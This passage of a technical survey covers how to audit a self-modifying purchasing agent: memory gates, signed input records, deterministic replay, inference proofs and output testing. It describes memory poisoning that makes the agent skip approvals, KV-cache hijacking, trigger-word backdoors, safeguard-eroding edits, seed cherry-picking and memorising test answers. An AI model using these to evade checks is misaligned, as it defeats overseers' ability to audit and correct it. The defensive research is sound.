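| No note based on a supplier's message without approval | The source | Waits if it came from the e-mail; passes if it came from the manager's orders | Not affected |
| No note that weakens company policy | The meaning | Stopped if the gate interprets it correctly | Not affected |

The first rule protects the order regardless of what the assistant has learned. The next two control what the assistant can save. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends that a memory gate check whether an entry's source and kind are allowed to influence later tasks at all, which is stricter than checking its relevance.

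Existing agents differ in how strictly they apply such rules. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Google's Gemini CLI requires approval before applying automatically extracted memories or skills, while Anthropic's Claude Code writes memories that the user can inspect and edit afterwards. *ETA* (2026), a system for agents that perform physical tasks, lets the model propose changes to its skills but not to its tools, controllers or safety rules. Each proposal must pass a fixed rule check and an isolated review, then two kinds of trial run.

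A gate can combine mechanical rules with rules that require interpretation. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) counts the examples an edit adds to the agent's files. It also uses a language model to score whether the edit copies test questions and answers into those files, and rejects the edit if the score is too high.

Rules about form can miss information that the agent infers. In the tests for *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), a gate removed protected fields from data before the agent received it, but four answers still contained an exact protected value that the agent had reconstructed from the remaining data.

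Checking one change at a time can also miss problems that develop over a series of edits. *HarnessX* (2026) reports a run in which a gate accepted five similar edits before a sixth lowered the agent's test results by 14%, although none of the edits broke the gate's rule. *Masked Erosion* (2026) studies edits that remove a safeguard but still pass because another safeguard covers for it. Repeated edits of this kind can use up the spare protection. One stricter rule in the study accepts an edit only if the agent would stay protected after losing any one of its remaining safeguards.

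The fourth rule in the table needs a person or a model as judge. An attestation report can identify the model and its instructions, but it is just as valid when the model's decision is wrong. A judge that rejected harmless notes as often as PerMIT's judges rejected harmless requests would hold back between 36 and 144 of the month's 449 other notes. It might still accept the supplier note, because the text doesn't show whether the company has changed its policy. *Kairos* describes this as a general limit, since a monitor can often only approximate where something came from and can't specify in advance what people will want.

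Putting the gate at the order lets the company avoid that judgement for approvals, but not for every effect of a note. Suppose the assistant had instead written that this supplier always offers the best value. It would recommend the supplier repeatedly, a second person would sign each order, and the gate would correctly allow them all.

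## Recording the full input behind each output

If the assistant keeps recommending one supplier without breaking a rule, a gate has nothing to block. The company can still find out what led to each recommendation by keeping a signed record of the exact input the model received.

### One record for every channel

The agent state, which the bank's attestation report leaves out, can affect a model's output only through the input that the scaffold builds for each call. Let I be that complete input, c the sampling settings, such as the temperature, and r the seed, a number from which the software derives its random choices. If inference is deterministic, the same values always give the same output:

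y = F(θ, ρ, I, c, r)

The report already covers the weights θ and the runtime ρ. A signed hash of I, c, r and y covers the rest, and the company doesn't have to know in advance which files matter. Here is a possible breakdown of the input behind the day-10 order, with invented sizes.

| Part of the input | Tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and tool descriptions | 9,900 | Prompt file and tool folder |
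| Five retrieved notes | 100 | Memory file |
| Contracts and price lists | 60,000 | Document index |
| Messages and tool results from the current task | 30,000 | The employee, supplier websites, the payment service |

The hash covers all 100,000 tokens, including the roughly 20 in the supplier note. The recorder should hash the tokens rather than the text, because a changed chat template can turn the same text into different tokens.

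The formula describes only one model call, not what happens afterwards. When the assistant uses its day-12 script, the model outputs only a command to start the script, so the record must also include a hash of the file that the command runs. The script's text is also in an earlier record, because the model output it on day 12.

Content can affect y without appearing in I. To save time, inference servers keep intermediate results, called the KV cache, for text they have already processed. *Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) cites an attack called HijackKV, in which reusing these results lets an attacker's content influence the response to someone else's request. The paper's own inference engine, also called Vosti, reuses a saved result only after checking that exactly the same tokens precede it.

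### From assembly to audit

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes most of the procedure for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency keeps its scoring rubric secret from applicants but wants auditors to be able to check how each score came about. For the purchasing assistant, the steps would be:

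1. The scaffold assembles the complete input inside the TEE, and a recorder hashes it.
2. The model runs with the recorded settings and seed.
3. The recorder hashes the output before it leaves the TEE.
4. The recorder signs both hashes with the settings, the seed, a record number and a timestamp. It uses a key that it created inside the TEE and that the attestation report certifies.
5. The company adds the signed record to a tamper-evident log and stores the text separately.
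6. In a dispute, the company hands over the text. The bank hashes it, compares the result with the record, and can run the call again.

Bicakci's version has no field for a seed, because its auditors check the record without repeating the evaluation. Bicakci recommends keeping the log in a Merkle tree, as web browsers' certificate logs do, so that anyone can detect a deleted or altered entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors an agent's audit trail on a blockchain, outside the operator's control. A gap in the record numbers reveals a missing entry but not a call that bypassed the recorder, so every call has to go through the recorder, as it would through a gate.

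Bicakci also records two hashes of each proposal, one of the original file and one of the cleaned version that the model receives. Cleaning removes hidden instructions, but a dishonest agency could also use it to remove passages that deserve a high score. The company could likewise hash each supplier e-mail before and after any filtering.

Like Omega, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) measures the model only once. It commits to the private inputs before the computation starts, then signs a statement that ties the model, the inputs and the system prompt to the output. By contrast, the signed replies in *Proof-of-Guardrail* cover the user's request but not the notes and documents that the scaffold adds to it.

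### Keeping the text or only the hashes

Suppose the assistant makes 200 model calls a day with an average input of 100,000 tokens, at about 4 bytes per token. The text comes to

200 × 100,000 × 4 bytes = 80 MB a day

With a 32-byte hash for each input, the hashes come to

200 × 32 bytes = 6.4 kB a day

In a year the company would accumulate about 29 GB of text or 2.3 MB of hashes.

Much of the text is repeated, because the scaffold sends the whole task history again with every call. Suppose the 200 calls belong to ten tasks of 20 calls each, and the input grows from 81,000 to 119,000 tokens over a task. The average is still 100,000, but each task contains only 119,000 tokens of unique text. If the company stores each passage once, along with a list of the passages in every input, it needs about 4.8 MB a day.

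As with the memory file, a hash alone is enough to show that a cleaned-up version of the day-10 input differs from the original. But if the company has deleted the text, nobody can recover the note from the 32-byte hash, so the bank wouldn't know what the order's input said.

One compromise is to keep the text for a limited time. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a system for auditing model providers, commits to evidence for every reply but checks only a random selection. The provider caches about 1 kB per token and can delete it after a set period if the user doesn't ask for an audit. This suits a user who can complain quickly, but the company might not notice a missing approval for weeks, so it would need a longer period.

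### Running a recorded call again

An auditor who has the text, the settings and the seed can load the approved weights and repeat the day-10 call. A matching output confirms that this input produced the order. The auditor can then delete the supplier note from the input and run the call again. If the assistant now asks for approval, the note is the likely reason it didn't ask before. Deleting the note can also change which random draws apply to which words, so the auditor should run both versions with many seeds.

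Repeating a call exactly is hard because computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. GPUs add millions of numbers, and according to *DiFR* (2025), the order often depends on how many requests the server processes together. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, other people's requests can also affect which ones are chosen.

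*EigenAI* (2026) settles disputes by checking that independent runs match exactly, so a single differing bit could make an honest operator look dishonest. If one chosen token changes, the model continues from different text, so every later token can change too.

Inference engines now offer deterministic modes. Qin and colleagues tested these modes by comparing logits, the model's raw scores for every possible next token. In one test they changed the batch of requests processed together. In another they compared generating a reply token by token with processing the finished reply in one pass, as an auditor would to save time. The table gives the number of comparisons in which every bit matched.

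| Engine and mode | Model | Different batches | Token by token against one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | Llama 3.1 8B | 177 of 296 | 53 of 384 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 |
| vLLM, default | Gemma 3 4B | 70 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Gemma 3 4B | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| Vosti | Both | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 |

The batch-invariant rows use FlashAttention 3, an attention program. Batch-invariant mode worked perfectly for one model but failed most one-pass comparisons for the other, so a company has to test its own combination of model and engine. A mismatch in the logits doesn't always change the chosen token, and Qin and colleagues don't assume the mismatches are bugs.

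Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and its designers proved it deterministic under stated assumptions. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than the default modes. The guarantee applies to one GPU and one fixed configuration, and it excludes mixture-of-experts models. The company would have to record the hardware and software versions, and the auditor would need the same ones. Determinism doesn't imply correctness, since an engine that always returned zeros would pass every comparison.

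*LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens the fast way, replays them in batches of a fixed shape, and rolls back when the results differ. The user receives only tokens that have passed the replay, so the system doesn't need to make every calculation deterministic.

If the auditor can't reproduce the setup, a statistical test can allow for rounding differences. Some methods compare the model's internal activity during the original run and a replay. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider can write any text, run the model over it afterwards, and record activity that matches, so these methods can't show that the model generated the text. Checking the chosen tokens against a known seed solves this problem. One such test distinguished a model with weights compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

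The seed must come from someone other than the operator. Suppose the assistant skips an approval for one seed in 20. An operator who wants the order to go through could try about 20 seeds and record only the run that skips the approval, which an auditor would then reproduce exactly. The bank can prevent this by supplying a nonce that the recorder uses to derive the seed, as long as the recorder also logs every attempt.

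### Checking without a second run

An auditor can rely on the TEE's signature instead of repeating the call, but then has to trust the hardware vendor and the recorder's code. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that this trust extends to the vendor's root keys, firmware and resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, estimate that a model takes 1 to 1.3 times as long to run inside a TEE as outside it.

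A cryptographic proof of inference removes that dependence on hardware. The operator commits to the weights once and then proves that those weights turned a given input into a given output. Checking the proof takes far less work than running the model. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it can keep the weights secret, because it reveals only that the statement is true.

These proofs have recently become much cheaper. In April 2026, Bicakci still thought they required too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) has since proved complete runs of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, on one GPU. A proof for 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Generating a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and checking one took 19 seconds on one processor core.

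The assistant's inputs are much longer. Solberg's longest test, with 16,384 tokens, took 398 seconds. If the time grew only in proportion to length, a 100,000-token call would take

(100,000 / 16,384) × 398 s ≈ 2,430 s

or about 40 minutes. Two hundred calls would need 135 GPU-hours, or six GPUs running day and night, at about $340 a day. The true cost would be higher, because part of the work grows with the square of the length. The company could afford proofs for disputed orders but probably not for every call.

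Sable proves the output of a model that uses only integers, because floating-point results vary from run to run. On Wikipedia text, the integer version's top token matched the ordinary model's at 86.3% of positions. The company would have to use the integer version for its real orders, so that the proof covers the model that placed them.

Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. At 200 proofs a day, the assistant would reach that number in 100 days. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg describes, hides the weights and works on a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. It handles windows of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only one token.

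| Method | What the auditor trusts | What the auditor needs | Cost per checked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE signature | The hardware vendor and the recorder | The signed record, and the text to learn what it said | 1 to 1.3 times the normal run, by Grigor and colleagues' estimate |
| Re-execution | The auditor's own machine | Weights, text, settings, seed and matching software | One more run |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the checking software | The proof and the statement it proves | 41 to 50 times the normal run in *Sable* |

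Other systems save time by checking less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with zkLLM, an earlier proof system that took 388 seconds for a run of Llama-2-7B. The newer method commits to the whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only the values along one path through the network. A proof can also cover more than one model call. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) proved a coding assistant's entire run in 99.74 seconds.

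### When the model belongs to someone else

If the company rents its model from an outside provider, it can't measure the weights or the runtime, and the bank needs evidence that the company didn't invent the model's replies. Grigor and colleagues designed VET for this case. In VET, an Agent Identity Document lists the model, the tools and the method for verifying each one, and the document's hash serves as the agent's identity.

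For the model, VET uses Web Proofs, which don't require the provider to change anything. When the company connects to the provider, an independent notary takes part in the encrypted connection. Neither the company nor the notary can complete the connection alone, and the notary can't read the messages. The notary then signs a commitment to the whole exchange, which shows that this provider's server sent this reply to this request.

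The alternative is a TEE proxy, which forwards the messages and signs them but has to process them unencrypted. Grigor and colleagues measured both methods with Claude Haiku 4.5 and requests of 500 bytes. A direct call took 1.80 seconds and a call through the proxy took 1.97. With a notary, the time rose from 2.46 seconds for the first call to 6.61 for the 32nd, because each call repeated the growing conversation. Their notary handled at most 64 kB in each direction per session, but one of the assistant's inputs is about 400 kB.

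The researchers also built a trading agent that fetches public market data through a TEE proxy and uses Web Proofs for the model's decisions. Each decision takes 5.8 seconds on average.

If the bank receives the whole day-10 exchange, it can find the supplier note in the request. But Web Proofs also let the company hide passages, to protect passwords and private prompts. If the company hides the retrieved notes, the bank can confirm the order without learning about the note. The company can also withhold whole exchanges or reuse an old one, because VET does not yet guarantee freshness.

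*AEX* (Guan, 2026) instead has the provider add a signature to its reply that ties the customer's request to the complete output. For replies that arrive in pieces, a hash chain reveals missing or reordered pieces. If an approved intermediary rewrites the request, it adds a signed receipt for the change. One mode also records which listed fields were absent, so an intermediary can't add them undetected.

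AEX covers the request that the customer sent, which may not be everything the model received. A provider can add its own instructions, retrieve documents or apply a filter, and Guan states that AEX does not rule out any of these. AEX doesn't identify the weights either. If the provider's own memory feature stored the supplier note, two identical requests could produce different orders, each with a valid signature. Song objects more broadly that signed receipts come from the party whose honesty is in question. A TEE on the provider's side could address part of this objection by signing a hash of the final input.

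Song's design covers hidden prompts. The provider publishes one commitment to its weights, prompts and sampling rules, and later proves that a reply is consistent with it without revealing any of them. To save work, the proof checks only a sample of the computation. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, so the method is far from practical for the models that providers sell.

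### Late evidence, remote tools and private text

The recorder signs the day-10 input whether or not it contains the supplier note, and the order goes ahead. The bank could demand the text before paying, but someone would have to read 100,000 tokens and recognise one sentence as a problem. Using a cryptographic proof would also delay the order by at least 40 minutes.

The record does not show how tools on other machines produce their results. If a supplier's website returns a price, the record contains the price but not the program or database behind it. A Web Proof can show that the supplier's server sent that price, but not that the price is correct. Song leaves out of scope whether outside tools return true results, and Grigor and colleagues assume that every outside service works as specified.

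The company may be unable to keep the text for privacy reasons. The inputs can contain employees' messages, salaries or confidential contracts, which the company may have to delete after a fixed time. If it keeps only the hashes, it can no longer use the inputs to explain an output.

Even the hashes can reveal information, because, as Guan warns, an attacker can hash likely requests and compare the results. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* states that hashes of private values reveal nothing about the original text, but this is true only of text that nobody can guess. A complete 100,000-token input is practically impossible to guess, but if the company has 400 suppliers and its notes follow a standard wording, an attacker could identify the exempt supplier from the hash of a single note in 400 attempts.

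The company could limit disclosure by hashing each part of the input separately and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree. It could then show the bank the supplier note without the other 99,980 tokens. To stop anyone from guessing the hidden parts and checking the guesses against the hashes, it should add a long random value to each part before hashing and keep that value secret until it reveals the part. Rerunning the call still requires the whole input. *EigenAI* handles this by decrypting the data inside a TEE, checking it there, and erasing the secrets afterwards.

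The company could also lose its logs, or someone could destroy them to hide a mistake. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by placing a watermark in the agent's memory. When an agent saves a fact, it often has several equally good ways to do so, such as linking it to either of two related notes. MEMMARK uses a secret key to choose among them in a way that looks like ordinary variation. An investigator with the key can later check whether the choices match it.

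In tests, the researchers recovered a complete 40-bit mark from the final memory alone, and the agents kept 99.6% of their score on questions about past conversations. The memory has to store some verification data with each entry. Each choice carries little more than one bit on average, so a full mark needs more than 30 choices. The mark can show that the company's assistant built up the memory, but not whether the supplier note came from the manager's three orders or from an e-mail.

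## Judging whether a detected change matters

Suppose the company's manifest covers the assistant's memory file and tool folder. The hashes then show that the memory file changed on day 9 and the tool folder on day 12, but not whether either change is harmful. The company has to decide whether to accept the new versions.

If an agent can write and run arbitrary code, no program can always determine correctly whether a new state of that agent is harmful.

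### Rice's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. Let φ_p be the function that program p computes. A set C of programs describes a behavioural property if it treats programs with the same behaviour alike:

φ_p = φ_q ⇒ (p ∈ C ⇔ q ∈ C)

A behavioural property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice's theorem states that for any such property, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program, always stop, and always answer correctly whether the program has the property.

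Each condition limits what the theorem rules out:

- The property must concern behaviour. Whether a script contains the name of a certain function is a question about its text, which a simple search can answer.
- The programs must be able to carry out any computation, without a limit on time or memory.
- The algorithm must handle every program. The theorem allows a checker that sometimes answers "unknown".

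To illustrate the proof, suppose a checker could always determine whether one of the assistant's scripts will ever place an order without approval. For any program e that has no access to the payment service, we could write a script that runs e and then places an unapproved order. The script breaks the rule exactly when e finishes, so the checker would also determine whether e finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it, so the checker can't exist.

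*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches for an even number that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. Tests of up to a million steps find nothing wrong, but nobody can currently certify the program. A record of the run would prove a violation if one occurred, but it can't prove that the next step is safe, however many safe steps it contains.

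Keeping the weights unchanged doesn't avoid the problem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) models an agent as a fixed language model that repeatedly asks a computer to run programs. One such agent runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, requests a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe again means predicting whether a program finishes. The agent's text can also serve as the program. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. It doesn't prove that the assistant's model is such a Transformer.

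*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no procedure can always decide whether a proposed self-change is a strict improvement. The proof constructs a change that runs the checker on itself and is an improvement exactly when the checker rejects it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no algorithm can certify, for every system that rewrites itself without restriction, that the system will stay safe. It adds that this does not mean such systems are unsafe.

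### What changes for a finite machine

The assistant's computer has finite memory, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it directly. A deterministic program with finite memory either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself forever. A checker could in principle run the program until one of these happens. But even 1,000 bytes of memory allow 2^8000 states, or roughly 10^2408, so the run could take far too long to finish.

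Franco and Gershenson find that safety becomes decidable when the agent's context, values and running time are limited, but that deciding it is PSPACE-complete, even for a checker with the agent's full description. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for them. Pérez-Acle proves a similar result for time limits. If scripts may run for an hour, a checker that is always right needs about an hour for some of them, so it saves little time over running them in isolation.

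These are worst-case results. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty came from programs designed to defeat the checker, not from typical ones. Random programs are not much like the scripts an agent writes, so the simulations are weak evidence of how often the assistant would produce a hard case.

A checker can stay reliable by rejecting whatever it can't verify. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must reject. The company could accept order scripts that follow a fixed template with a required approval step, and reject all others, including some that are safe.

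No program can reliably judge the day-9 note from the assistant's files alone, however much computing power it has. The note is correct if the company has exempted the supplier from second approval and harmful if it hasn't, and the files can be identical in both cases. A judge also needs the company's actual policy, from a source that the assistant can't edit.

### What output tests miss

The company can also test how the assistant behaves after a change. In the main study behind DIB-Bench, the benchmark with the six-part manifest, Su and colleagues measured how often such tests accept an altered system. They altered one component at a time and gave 120 tasks to the original and to each of the six altered versions. Repeating this with three pairs of models and three random seeds produced 7,560 outputs (3 × 3 × 7 × 120). They scored every output with fixed rules and two language-model judges.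 The table shows the share of outputs that each method accepted.

| System | Fixed rules | Qwen3-8B as judge | GPT-5-nano as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.6% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Different model | 95.2% | 92.9% | 98.6% |
| Altered system prompt | 95.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Altered tools | 92.7% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Altered retrieval | 89.0% | 87.7% | 94.6% |
| Altered software dependency | 97.4% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
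| Altered output processing | 61.9% | 62.3% | 77.4% |
| Average of the altered versions | 88.6% | 89.3% | 94.1% |

Su and colleagues conclude that stronger judges accept more altered systems because they are better at recognising correct answers, and most alterations left the answers correct. But those judges also accepted more outputs from the original system. The gap in acceptance rates between the original and altered versions is 9.0 percentage points with fixed rules, 10.6 with Qwen3-8B and 5.6 with GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano was the worst at telling them apart, but three scoring methods are too few to establish a trend.

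Asking the judge to look for tampering did not help. When told to flag signs that a system had departed from its declared policy, GPT-5-nano flagged 54.0% of the original's outputs and 52.6% of the prompt-altered version's. Stricter fixed rules lowered the average acceptance rate for altered versions to 73.1%, but they also rejected 14.6% of the original's outputs.

Tests revealed a change when they covered the behaviour it affected. The version with altered output processing passed none of the secret-keeping tasks, and the version with altered tools passed only 64% of the tool-choice tasks. The company's 20 test orders would miss a skipped approval, but a test that checks for a second signature could catch it.

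Some changes affect only certain requests. Su and colleagues first tested a hidden trigger word on Qwen2.5-7B, then repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. On ordinary tasks, all three altered systems made the same decisions as the originals at least 96.6% of the time. When the trigger was present, 81.0% of outputs were harmful for Qwen2.5-7B, 48.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 100% for Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers attribute the differences to the models' capability. That is plausible for the two Qwen models, but the Llama model differs from them in other ways too.

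The day-9 note also has a trigger, though nobody planted it. The note matters mainly when someone asks for an order from one particular supplier.

### How many samples a test needs

Su and colleagues derive a limit on what any test of outputs can achieve. Let A be the original system and B the altered one, and let the test inputs x come from a distribution D. The average difference between their outputs is

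ε = E_(x~D)[TV(A(x), B(x))]

The total variation distance (TV) between A and B is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outputs. It is 0 if their outputs have the same distribution and 1 if A and B have no outputs in common.

A tester draws N independent inputs, records the outputs, and decides whether the system is A or B. The tester's advantage is how often the test flags B minus how often it flags A. A test that flags B 60% of the time and A 10% of the time has an advantage of 0.5.

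To find the limit, start with N samples from A and replace them one at a time with samples from B. Each replacement can change the probability of a flag by at most ε. After N replacements, all the samples come from B, so

advantage ≤ Nε

If ε = 0.001, an advantage of 0.5 requires

N ≥ 0.5 / 0.001 = 500

samples. This is a minimum, and 500 samples may not be enough. Su and colleagues also show that a suitable test can keep its error rate below δ with (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) samples. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 7.4 million. The number is much smaller if the altered system sometimes does something that the original never does. If one test order in 1,000 now skips the approval, about 3,000 orders give a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

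If ε = 0, the advantage is zero for any number of samples, but a manifest that covers the changed component reveals the change without sampling. Su and colleagues give as an example their trigger experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, in which all decisions on the ordinary tasks matched. Matching decisions do not quite prove that ε = 0, because the wording could still differ.

For a trigger that appears in one of every 10,000 inputs, random probing takes

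1 / (1/10,000) = 10,000

probes on average to find the first one. There is a 37% chance that 10,000 probes contain no trigger at all, and a 95% chance of finding one takes about 30,000. If the assistant handles ten tasks a day, 10,000 tasks are almost three years of work.

The company can avoid most of this search by reading what changed. The old and new memory files differ by a sentence about one supplier, so the tester can go straight to requesting orders from that supplier. The tester still has to repeat the request because the model's output varies. If the note makes the assistant skip approval in one in 20 such orders, 59 test orders give a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

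### Testing tools on other machines

When a tool runs on someone else's server, the company can't hash its code or compare versions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, identify such a tool by its answers:

1. When the company approves the tool, ProbeID sends it a bank of valid test requests, or probes, and stores the answers.
2. Before a later use, it secretly picks some of these probes and sends them again.
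3. It removes details that always vary, such as timestamps, and measures how far the new answers differ from the stored ones.
4. It refuses the tool if the difference is too large. If several tools claim to be the approved one, it picks the closest, or none if the result is unclear.

Suppose every impostor's average distance from the stored answers exceeds the genuine tool's by at least γ, on a scale from 0 to 1. With n + k candidates, ProbeID picks a correct tool with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of probes m satisfies

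m > (2/γ²) ln(2(n + k)/δ)

For γ = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and ten candidates, 300 probes are enough. For 100 candidates, 415 are enough, though each candidate has to answer all of them. The formula assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates and that the answers to different probes are independent.

In tests with stored answers from real tools, ProbeID picked the genuine tool from among eight impostors that had copied its description in 95.6% of cases. Choosing by description was about as accurate as guessing, which is right one time in nine. A simple check for identical answers did as well as ProbeID, so the benefit comes from testing behaviour, not from ProbeID's measure of distance.

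Chen and colleagues also ran an agent on 16 tasks with tools that had started to return wrong values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools that passed however many probes ProbeID sent, because no probe in the bank could reveal their changes. One tool stored arrays of numbers between calls, and the probes referred to arrays they had never created. The other accepted only seven distinct probes, none of which produced a wrong value.

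The benchmark rated every task a success whether or not the wrong values were present, so a company that watched only the assistant's success rate would not have noticed them.

Chen and colleagues also sent the same probes to 59 real tools for eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their answers although their version numbers stayed the same. Three were weather tools with new content, one recommended documentation pages, and three worded their error messages differently after a reinstallation. They found no evidence of malice in any of the seven, so someone still has to judge whether a changed answer matters, just as with a changed hash.

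ProbeID can't detect a tool that answers correctly while secretly copying the company's data elsewhere. A tool that can recognize the probes can answer them correctly and change how it responds to everything else. Each check can take up to 512 calls, and the company has to record new answers after a legitimate update.

### Certificates for properties and test results

The bank wants evidence that someone else has run these tests on the assistant it is dealing with. Sadeghi and Stüble (2004), in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, proposed attesting what a system does instead of which software it contains. They worried that vendors could use lists of approved hashes to shut out alternatives such as Linux, and that every security update would produce an unapproved hash.

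Ideally, the hardware would work out a system's properties from its configuration. Sadeghi and Stüble call this "difficult, if not impossible" in practice, so they rely on a trusted third party. The third party evaluates a configuration S_0 and signs a certificate that it has property P:

cert(S_0, P)

A third party certifies that a configuration S_0 has property P. The attesting machine measures its current configuration S, and the certificate counts only if S = S_0. The relying party can accept any configuration with a certificate for P, and some versions of the protocol keep the configuration secret. The check still uses the hash, but the third party decides whether the configuration it identifies has P. If someone later finds a flaw in S_0, the third party must revoke the certificate or let it expire.

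*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) replaces the third party's judgement with a test that runs in a TEE. The model's provider and the auditor each encrypt what they send, so neither can read the other's material. The TEE runs the auditor's code and data on the model, then signs a statement that links the hashes of the code, data and model to the result. Later, another TEE loads the model for users and stops if the model's hash differs from the one in the audit.

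The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a GPU without a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expect the cost difference to be much smaller once the TEE includes a GPU. The signed result is a score, such as a 2.4% rate of toxic outputs, and the user has to decide whether that is good enough.

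Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, use a trusted execution environment with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For each evaluation, their system produces a statement containing the hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the test data and the score. A standard knowledge test of Llama-3.1-8B took 7.93 minutes with attestation and 7.73 without. A translation test took about two hours either way. The test itself therefore takes up most of the time needed for a new certificate.

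Neither system's statement about a test covers an agent's memory. Schnabl and colleagues require every session to start without stored data. PAL\*M can sign the hash of a chat history along with a reply, but its statement about an evaluation has no place for notes or tools. Chantasantitam and colleagues do allow for additional measurements, so the company could extend the statement to include the assistant's state s:

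Sign(H(θ), H(ρ), H(s), H(test), score)

Suppose the company obtains such a statement on day 1, when the memory file is empty. If s includes the memory file, the statement goes out of date when the assistant writes its first note, because H(s) changes. If s excludes it, the statement still matches on day 10, but the assistant that places the order differs from the one that passed the test because its memory file now contains notes.

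To renew the certificate after a change from s to s′, the company can run the test again or show that the change is irrelevant to the property:

P(s) ⇒ P(s′)

Sadeghi and Stüble use a similar rule for updates. A machine may transfer its protected keys to a new configuration only with a certificate that the new configuration has the same property as the old one.

The best way to show that a change is irrelevant to a property is to show that code prevents the change from affecting it. If a gate requires a signed approval for every order, and edits to the memory file can't change the gate or its rules, then no note in that file can remove the requirement. Judging relevance by a note's subject is much less reliable. In experiments by Dabas and colleagues, a remark about how a user reads novels could change the settings the model chose for an unrelated task.

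### Testing each change, testing in batches or restricting changes

A company that wants a valid certificate for a changing agent can test after every change, test changes in batches, or limit what changes can do. The table compares these options for the assistant's 15 notes a day, using the eight-minute knowledge test as a rough guide to testing time. Agent tests usually take longer because each task has many steps.

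| Option | Tests in 30 days | Testing time per day | When a note takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test after every note | 450 | 2 hours | After its own test |
| Test once a night | 30 | 8 minutes | The next morning |
| Restrict what notes can affect | One after each change to the restriction | Almost none | Immediately |

With a two-hour test, checking every note would take 30 hours a day, so a single machine couldn't keep up. If a harmless state fails by chance 2% of the time, testing every note would also give the company nine false alarms a month, compared with fewer than one from nightly tests.

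With nightly testing, the assistant would work with the memory that passed the previous night's test and save new notes in a separate file. After each successful test, the company would merge the two files and obtain a new certificate. The day-9 note could not affect an order on day 9, and it would reach the model on day 10 only if the test had missed it. However, useful notes would also have to wait until morning.

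If the test fails, the company has to find the cause among 15 notes. It can remove half of them, test again, and repeat with whichever half contains the problem. This takes at most four more tests if a single note is responsible, but longer if several notes cause the failure only in combination. Franco and Gershenson prove that agents can be safe separately but unsafe together, and notes can interact similarly. The company should therefore test the whole new memory file rather than the new notes alone.

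The company should also run the test on a copy of the state and discard that copy afterwards. Otherwise the assistant could save notes about the test orders, and the certificate would be out of date as soon as the test ended. The assistant also shouldn't have access to the test orders beforehand, because it could store the right answers to them without behaving differently in other cases.

Restricting changes avoids the delay but protects only the properties that someone has written as rules. A mixture is practical for the purchasing assistant. A gate can enforce the second approval, so the certificate for that property depends on the gate and not on the notes. New tools appear about once a month, so the company can test each one thoroughly. It can test the notes every night, with extra test orders for each supplier that the new notes mention.

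Those nightly tests can also look for effects that no rule covers, such as the assistant favouring one supplier because of a note. The company could run the same 100 requests with and without the day's notes. If the supplier's share of recommendations rose from 20% to 60% with the notes, a buyer could compare the supplier's prices and delivery times with its competitors' before allowing the notes into the memory file.
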